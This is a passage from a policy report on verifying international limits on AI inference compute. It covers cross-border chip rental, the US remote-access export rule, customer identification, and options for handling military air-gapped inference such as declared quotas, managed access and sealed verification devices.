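A rule based on territory would assign the requests to Malaysia, where the chips are. A rule based on who owns the hardware would assign them to Japan, and one based on who owns the service, to France. A rule based on use would assign them to Brazil. None would assign them to China, because the developer has no part in running a model that someone else has downloaded. If the developer kept the weights private and served the model itself, it would also be the provider.

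Hardware can be left out of every country's total if countries choose different rules. Say the service occupies 1,000 H100e in Malaysia, a Japanese company owns the hardware, and Brazilian users account for 60% of the work. A territorial rule would add 1,000 to Malaysia's total, and a hardware ownership rule would add 1,000 to Japan's. A rule based on use would add 600 to Brazil's total and divide the other 400 among other countries. Any of these rules would count each chip once if every country followed it. But if Malaysia counted only chips that Malaysian companies owned, and Japan counted only chips in Japan, neither total would include the 1,000 H100e. Each government would have a reason to prefer the rule that made its own total smaller.

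Counting the inference run on a country's territory is the easiest to verify, because inspectors can compare the count with import and electricity records. But France could then stay within its limit while French companies served French users from Malaysia. Counting inference by where it is used would prevent this, but the verifier would have to rely on the provider's records of where its customers are, which can be wrong when a customer reaches the service through an intermediary in another country.

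American export law adds a sixth connection. US controls apply to the chips, so a foreign data center operator can be liable for what it hosts, according to a legal briefing from Mondaq (2026). If the Malaysian data center uses advanced Nvidia chips, the US government can set conditions on them, although none of the five places in the example is in the US.

### How far away the chips can be

Distance barely slows most requests. Xia and colleagues put the delay between regions at up to 200 milliseconds, which adds only 0.7% to the time it takes to generate a 1,000-token answer at 35 tokens a second. Because the text streams to the user, the first word comes slightly later and the rest arrives at the usual speed.

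The delay adds little to long agent tasks either. A cyber attack run of 100 million tokens, like those in AISI's tests, would take just under two days on a cluster of 16 H100s. If the agent sent a new request for every 1,000 tokens it wrote, it would send about 3,800 requests, and the delays would total about 13 minutes.

Some uses need nearby chips. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip to a site 10,000 kilometers away takes at least 100 milliseconds, however good the equipment is. People would notice that delay in a spoken conversation, and it could be dangerous in a machine that has to react to its surroundings.

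Data-residency rules tie some other inference to a place by requiring companies to keep certain data within a country or region. China's Cybersecurity Law, for example, requires operators of critical infrastructure to store in China the personal information they collect there, with exceptions for transfers that pass a security assessment. A hospital or bank under such rules may have to use a model at a local site, where the host state's inspectors could find it. The rules do little to restrict an agent that searches for software flaws, because its requests need not contain personal data. They could also prevent a local provider from sending its logs to an international verifier.

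### Chips rented in third countries

Epoch AI's estimates imply that about 18% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is outside the United States and China, or about 3.6 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

Some inference hosted abroad runs in Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). American export controls prevented Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but appeared to let them rent the same chips abroad. Other companies built data centers in neighboring countries to serve them.

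The Shanghai startup INF Tech reportedly gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia this way. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which relays an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, describes 32 GB200 racks and a deal worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it found the Chinese customer. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for Kimi models, about 77,000 tokens a second per rack, the racks could generate about 213 billion tokens a day. DeepSeek's whole service generated 168 billion on the day for which it published figures.

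The allegations against larger companies concern training. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in rented Southeast Asian data centers. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. None of this establishes how much inference Chinese companies run abroad, but the hardware could be used for inference as well as training.

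Models can be moved across borders more easily than chips. When Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to defend itself, it needed the weights from China but didn't need a data center there. Counting the Chinese models in use would therefore be of little help in determining where the inference happened.

The Gulf states have also gained access to large numbers of chips. In May 2025 the United States reached deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that allowed significant exports, with strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of users, according to Mondaq. Even one large site in such a country could matter to a limit on inference. A 500-megawatt site would hold 445,000 H100e, at the 890 H100e per megawatt that Epoch AI used for OpenAI's suppliers. That is about a quarter of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

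### The American rule on remote access

For years US export law treated renting out a chip differently from exporting one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's November 2026 rule, mentioned earlier as a model for identifying customers at small clouds, narrows that position considerably. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

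A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data center that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measures each chip's arithmetic performance, summed over all the chips. Covered companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or five GB200 racks would exceed the threshold. The 32 racks in Indonesia would have had almost seven times the threshold amount.

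The rule also applies after chips are delivered. If a data center begins to serve covered companies above the threshold, whoever controls the chips needs a license for the new use, even if someone else imported them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers already providing such access when the rule took effect on November 19 have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

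The rule covers inference as well as training, because it restricts access to computing power whatever the customer does with it. Its one notable exception supports this reading. A data center needs no license if it provides covered companies with computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, and the exporter reports the arrangement. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the exception excludes any system that generates new content. A Chinese shopping site could therefore rent thousands of H100s in Malaysia to rank products but not to run a chatbot. BIS would then face the same problem as anyone verifying a limit on inference, because somebody would have to check that chips declared for ranking were used for nothing else.

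The rule may apply even when no covered company rents a chip. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license when a customer uses remote access to train or supply models for covered companies. The French company in the example could therefore need a license if it served enough Chinese businesses from Malaysia, although BIS may have to clarify whether answering their requests counts as supplying them with a model.

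The threshold has two weaknesses as a limit on inference. It ignores memory, so an H200 counts the same as an H100 even though the H200 can hold a larger model. It also allows a fairly large service. At the slower rate calculated earlier for Kimi K2.6, 750 H100s could generate about 11 billion tokens a day, or 6% of DeepSeek's daily output in February 2025.

A company could also try to rent from several data centers and stay below the threshold at each. BIS adds up the access at "linked" data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This definition suits inference better than the draft treaty's definition of a cluster, because copies of a model in different buildings often share a load balancer. It is less clear whether data centers with different owners would count as linked if only the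 customer's software connected them.

The rule doesn't apply to chips in the United States, since nobody has exported them. Under this rule, a Chinese company that can't rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia without a license could still rent them in Virginia. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation, and then issued the rule before the bill became law.

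### Identifying customers and locating chips

Before the November rule, Nvidia had told data center operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If that were the only restriction, a site with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese firms. The rule's fixed threshold is much stricter, but a supplier can apply it only if it knows who the data center's customers are and who owns them.

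National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS therefore expects suppliers to keep records of the data center's own customer checks, which must cover indirect ownership. In the example, a Chinese parent company would make the French provider a covered customer, even if all the provider's staff and users were outside China. The checks would identify the provider but would not reveal the shop in Brazil or what it asked.

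Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, proposed giving cloud companies more of this work. They argued that clouds can apply controls more precisely than chip exporters can, because a cloud already measures each customer's use for billing and can cut off access at any time. American clouds would verify the identity of customers above a threshold and report every six months how much computing power each region had contracted. They would also compare their lists of customers just below the threshold, using a cryptographic method that reveals only the customers two clouds have in common. This would help a regulator catch a customer that divided its rentals among clouds.

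Heim and Egan's proposal built on a 2023 executive order that told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers report foreign customers training very large models. The order, since revoked, set its threshold by the number of operations used in training, so it would have missed inference. The six-monthly totals in Heim and Egan's proposal would have included inference but not separated it from training.

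Congress is considering several related bills, and three are close to passing. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reported in early December 2026 that the last of the necessary lawmakers had agreed to include the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed that year's.

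| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 | Would it cover inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Authorize BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items | Passed the House in January; not law | Yes, if BIS wrote rules that included it |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and restrict remote access to them | Cleared for the defense bill; not law | Yes, through the restriction on remote access |
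| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips | Cleared for the defense bill; not law | Only by showing where the chips are |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment | Cleared for the defense bill; not law | Only by limiting the supply of chips |
| Cloud Security Act | Let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | Introduced in June | Possibly, but its sponsors are mainly concerned with training |

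The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act. Accounts of the AI Overwatch Act differ, probably because its text kept changing. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips, while Eastland describes one lasting at least 18 months.

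The Chip Security Act would be the most useful of these for a territorial count. Nvidia and other companies had objected through an industry group that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But in the week lawmakers agreed to attach the bill to the defense package, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install Fleet Intelligence, a program that can show US auditors where chips are. The program could help confirm that the 1,000 H100e in the example were in Malaysia, but it wouldn't show that they were serving a shop in Brazil.

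One part of the November rule already resembles a small chip register. Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. For these exempt shipments, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report of the product, quantity, total computing power, destination and any other users. The rule also removed a control on exporting the weights of certain closed models. BIS had introduced this control in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) but never enforced it. US policy now depends even more on where chips are and who uses them than on where developers send their models.

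### Reaching a host outside the agreement

Suppose Malaysia stayed out of an agreement that the other four countries in the example had joined, along with the United States and the other main chip-making states. The parties would still have several ways to influence the data center there.

Chip-making states could attach conditions to new chips. Very few governments can do this, because few companies design advanced chips, manufacture them or build the machines needed to make them. These governments could refuse a shipment without Malaysia's consent. The November rule also warns countries that tolerate evasion of import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

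Denying a host new chips would reduce its importance but leave it with the chips it already had. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a host with 5% of it would see its share fall to 1.9% in the first year after deliveries stopped. The host could still run as much inference as before, and would probably have better models to run. To control the older chips, the parties would need Malaysia's help or tracking that the operator couldn't defeat.

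Exporting countries can also change their policies. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. By May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, though Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped. By November the department was tightening its rules on renting. A host would have little reason to accept permanent inspections in return for conditions that might change within a year.

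France could require French providers to report all the chips they rent and tokens they generate, wherever the data center is, and count both toward a French limit. France wouldn't need a chip industry to do this, and the tiers of monitoring proposed for large providers could apply to their foreign sites too. Malaysia wouldn't have to approve a report filed in Paris, but it could keep French inspectors out of the data center and might forbid the company to hand over logs. The reporting duty would also end if the French company sold the service to a Malaysian one. Because the model is open-weight, the new owner could keep running it without permission from anyone in France or China.

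The parties could also restrict trade in inference. Their cloud companies could refuse customers from non-party states, much as the November rule restricts access for Chinese customers. This would give Malaysia a reason to join if its businesses depended on foreign clouds, but it would not affect the data center in Malaysia. To reduce demand for that data center's services, Brazil and France would have to forbid their own companies to buy inference from undeclared foreign sites. They could enforce this ban much more easily against a bank, whose large contract would appear in its accounts, than against one person with a subscription. Heim and Egan warned that a country acting alone could drive customers to less regulated places, so the restriction would work better if the largest markets adopted it together.

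Inspectors could count the chips on site only if Malaysia consented. Some host countries have already accepted or planned some of the measures this would require. The Gulf deals tied access to American chips to security and reporting requirements. In November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia shared those figures, a verifier would have much of the evidence it needed for a territorial count. Persuading Malaysia to accept a ceiling would be harder, because a ceiling would restrict the foreign business that many of the data centers were built to serve.

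## Government, military and air-gapped inference

A state could open its commercial data centers to inspectors and still refuse to show them what its armed forces run. Some military inference takes place on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. The US Defense Department has two large networks of this kind, SIPRNet and JWICS. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes SIPRNet as the network for classified information and JWICS as the one for top-secret material. A third network, NIPRNet, carries unclassified work and connects to the internet.

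### How a model runs behind an air gap

The developer gives a copy of the model's weights to the government or to the contractor that runs its servers. Staff check the file and carry it into the air-gapped network, for example on a disk. Users then send their requests to servers inside the network, and nothing has to leave it. To update the model, someone carries in a new file.

A lawsuit has produced unusually good evidence about what a developer can see after its model is deployed. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in early 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. One of the government's arguments was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Ramasamy, who built the Anthropic team that works with defense agencies, denied this in a sworn declaration.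 He said Anthropic loses all access once Claude is on an air-gapped system run by a contractor, and that the Pentagon has to approve and install any change, according to AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals*. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that the company also cannot read what military users type.

The government later backed away from its argument. In the *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026), the judge found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" such access. The government had wanted to show the opposite, so the finding is stronger evidence than the company's word alone.

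A verifier would therefore lose most of the evidence that a commercial provider could supply. The developer has no log of requests. Its customer records show one customer, the department, but not how many people or agents use the model. Monitors on outside networks record no requests because none cross the boundary. The verifier can still see chip purchases, buildings and power lines, which help it search for undeclared sites but reveal little about what a known site is doing.

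*Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a different arrangement. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, the company operates and updates the safety software around them, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. OpenAI claims that it can therefore check independently whether the military respects its limits. A cloud can still be isolated from the internet, since cloud companies run separate regions for governments. OpenAI may know much more about its military users than Anthropic did, but it could hardly give a foreign verifier records of classified requests. These arrangements may change. *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* (MeriTalk) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a study of, among other things, how vendors could access customer data on classified networks.

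### What governments and companies have disclosed

Most of the public evidence is American. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 2026 press release from the War Department, lists eight companies that will put their technology on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Noury (2026) reports in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* that the department didn't immediately answer a question about the financial terms.

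The values of two earlier contracts are public. Anthropic's, from the summer of 2025, was worth $200 million. Google had a contract of the same size for unclassified systems and amended it in April 2026 to cover classified work, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Such contracts can also pay for staff and software, so neither value is enough to work out how many chips the military uses.

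The user numbers are for the War Department's GenAI.mil, which is an unclassified platform. The department reported that 1.3 million people had used it in five months, and RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT і Grok заходять у Пентагон* later put the figure at more than 1.7 million out of 3 million staff. According to *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Jamison, 2026), the platform's versions of ChatGPT and Grok are approved only for controlled unclassified information. The department also counted hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, but one official complained to DefenseScoop of being unable to build agents there. The department and the official may mean different things by "agent".

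The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September 2026 that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. The department had thus replaced the model behind most of this work within months. If an agreement had allowed only certain models, a verifier outside the network would have had no independent way to notice the change.

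Oracle has disclosed that it runs ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, some of them for top-secret work (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). A region can contain one data center or several, so the number of regions doesn't show how many chips they hold.

American legislators and journalists have struggled to learn more. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, criticizes how little the Defense Department tells Congress and the public about its use of these tools. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract records that The Intercept had to sue to get.

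There is much less evidence about other countries. The Chinese military procurement documents mentioned earlier show that the armed forces want advanced American chips, but not which models run on those chips or how much they are used. Any military, including China's, could use an open-weight model without a contract, because its staff could download the weights and carry them across an air gap without telling the developer. OpenAI lists partnerships on cyber defense with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These partnerships don't establish that any of the partners runs OpenAI's models on a classified network.

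### What the legal exclusions leave out

Existing AI law mostly does not cover this area. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company uses them. The Act still covers a system that also has a civilian purpose.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defense entirely (Article 3(4)). A state also doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions (Article 3(2)).

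The exclusions suit the AI Act and the convention better than they would suit a limit on inference. These laws mainly protect people from unsafe products and violations of their rights, and other law also governs what armies do. Rival states would agree to limit inference partly because each fears what the other could do with a large amount of it. A limit that excluded the armed forces would leave out some of the users that rivals fear most.

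The exclusion would also be easy to evade. If a state with 1 million H100e transferred 200,000 to its defense ministry, the total covered by the agreement would fall by a fifth without the state switching off a chip. Restricting the exclusion to chips used "exclusively" for military purposes would do little to prevent this, because inspectors would have to see what the chips were running to check, and the exclusion would keep them out.

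The earlier rule for a tolerable remainder shows what an exclusion costs. With G for the government's exempt capacity, it becomes

U + E + G < D

In the earlier example, the forbidden operation needed 50,000 H100e (D), small clusters supplied up to 8,000 (U), and two companies under government direction could hide 20,000 from accurate auditors (E). The rule then holds only if G is below 22,000. A full exclusion sets no limit on G, so the verifier could not know whether the rule held.

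### A declared quota

Instead of a full exclusion, each government could have a fixed quota of chips whose use nobody inspects. Similarly, under paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, a state can withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows, such as submarine propulsion. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition.

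A chip register would let a verifier check such a quota without entering a base. If a government had a quota of 20,000 H100e, the verifier would record that many leaving the monitored supply and would not ask where they went. To replace a broken or outdated chip, the government would hand in the old one for destruction, so that replacements did not increase its stock. The quota would have to include commercial chips that run government work, because the Pentagon uses hardware that belongs to its suppliers.

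A quota of this size would allow substantial inference. At the rate given earlier for Kimi K2.6, 20,000 H100s could generate about 286 billion tokens a day, 1.7 times DeepSeek's output in February 2025. They would form 1,250 clusters of 16, slightly more than the highest earlier estimate of the number needed to run the 30,000 agents that Anthropic had at work in August 2026, assuming a model like Kimi K2.6. The quota would leave fewer chips for testing new training methods, which may matter more for automated research.

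The quota would also have to shrink. If the forbidden operation needed only about 28,000 H100e a year later, as in the earlier calculation, there would be almost no room left for a quota. Defense ministries would probably object to giving up chips every year. Rivals would doubt the count as long as they suspected a state of having unregistered chips, such as smuggled ones.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state admit inspectors without showing them everything. One state can demand a short-notice inspection at any site in another, including a military base. The inspected state then negotiates what the inspectors may see, a procedure called managed access. Under Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, the inspected state can cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and restrict the chemical analysis to whether a sample contains a listed chemical. It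 can also have inspectors pick a share of the buildings at random to inspect.

If inspectors could enter eight of the 40 buildings at a base, they would have a 20% chance of finding undeclared chips held in only one building. If five buildings held them, the chance of finding at least one of the five would be 69%. Inspectors could count racks with the screens covered, so the procedure suits a limit on the number of chips.

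Challenge inspections suit rules about use much less well. Chemicals leave residues, but an operator can erase a model and its records. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. Inspectors can watch the exits before they enter, which makes it harder to remove chips but doesn't prevent the operator from deleting files. No challenge inspection took place in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little experience of managed access at a site where the host has something to hide.

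Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, so that inspections don't expose other secrets, and away from other computing, which would make power readings harder to interpret. They think states could do this within one or two years. Baker and colleagues borrow the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design, which could help rule out hidden rooms.

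### Devices that answer yes or no

Inspectors can sometimes check an object without looking inside it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had the same first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts how inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons. The article warns that a model's weights give off no comparable signal, but suggests that tracking the computing power of military AI could be a place to start.

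A sealed power meter, for example, could report only whether a site had stayed below an agreed load. The parties would have to lower that load as chips became more efficient. At the efficiencies given earlier for Google's Omaha site, a load that supports 20,000 H100e in 2026 would support about 55,000 by late 2028.

The scheme from Harack and colleagues could in principle answer questions about use with a yes or no. They designed it assuming that armies and intelligence agencies would be among those inspected. But the operator has to send sampled records to a neutral data center, and for a military site those could be war plans. The devices are also a risk. A device that released one 32-byte commitment a day would release less than 12 kilobytes a year, far too little to carry many documents, but a tampered device could leak an encryption key in a single commitment. Both sides would therefore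 need to inspect the devices. A government might also prefer to release the results months later, when they would reveal less about current operations, but this would delay a rival's learning of a violation by the same amount of time.

Harack and colleagues also propose research on data centers in containers, which inspectors could verify before the military moved them to a secret location. Inspectors would not learn the location, but the monitoring would have to keep working after the move.

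| Option | What the state reveals | What a rival still has to worry about | Chips on board weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Nothing | Any amount of secret inference | Exempt |
| Declared quota | The total number of chips | Forbidden uses within the quota, and chips outside the register | Can count toward the total |
| Managed access | Some sites and the chips in them | Uses that operators conceal before inspectors enter | Inspectors might count stored weapons, but not those in the field |
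| Yes-or-no devices | The answers, and anything the devices leak | Chips without a device | Hard to cover, because weapons move and owners can change the software |

### Inference on board weapons

A limit on volume would miss little inference if it excluded weapons. If 10,000 drones each had a processor as capable as a top gaming card and ran a small model at the earlier rate of 36 tokens a second, together they would produce 360,000 tokens a second. That is about a ninth of what the quota of 20,000 H100s could generate with a much larger model. Real drones would probably have weaker processors.

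Harack and colleagues see only limited prospects for verifying rules about what weapons may do. OpenAI tries to avoid the problem by keeping its models off weapons, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would require a model on board. But a model in a data center could also send a weapon instructions by radio while the connection lasted. The contract forbids using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

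Google's terms appear to be looser than OpenAI's. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI kept control of its own, according to a report by The Information cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). More than 580 Google employees had urged the company to refuse classified work because it couldn't monitor or limit use on air-gapped networks, The Next Web reports. A treaty that relied on developers to enforce rules about weapons would have the same weakness.

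### Whether governments would agree

The American dispute suggests that a defense ministry may strongly resist outside control. The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes" and would not accept two restrictions from an American supplier, so it would presumably be even less willing to let a rival state restrict the models it uses. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official who now works at OpenAI, advised American negotiators in November 2026 to be "very aware" of what information they could expect in return for what they shared. Even a count of chips could help a rival judge how ready a country is for a conflict.

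Leaving military inference unlimited raises an equally serious objection, because each government would have to assume that the other was moving its most important work to air-gapped systems. The companies that signed the Pentagon's agreements include several of the largest owners and users of AI chips, so they already have the hardware and the customer for such a move. A government that kept to the limit might fall behind one that didn't, and would have no evidence of this until the other side used its advantage.

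States have sometimes accepted inspections of their most sensitive weapons, as under the missile treaty. But they have failed to agree on inspections for biological weapons, where, as with AI, the same equipment has civilian and military uses. A declared quota would be less intrusive than the other forms of checking, because no foreign inspector would have to enter a military site. However, it would limit only dangers that need more chips than the quota allows, so it would not prevent AI from helping with biological weapons or many cyber attacks.
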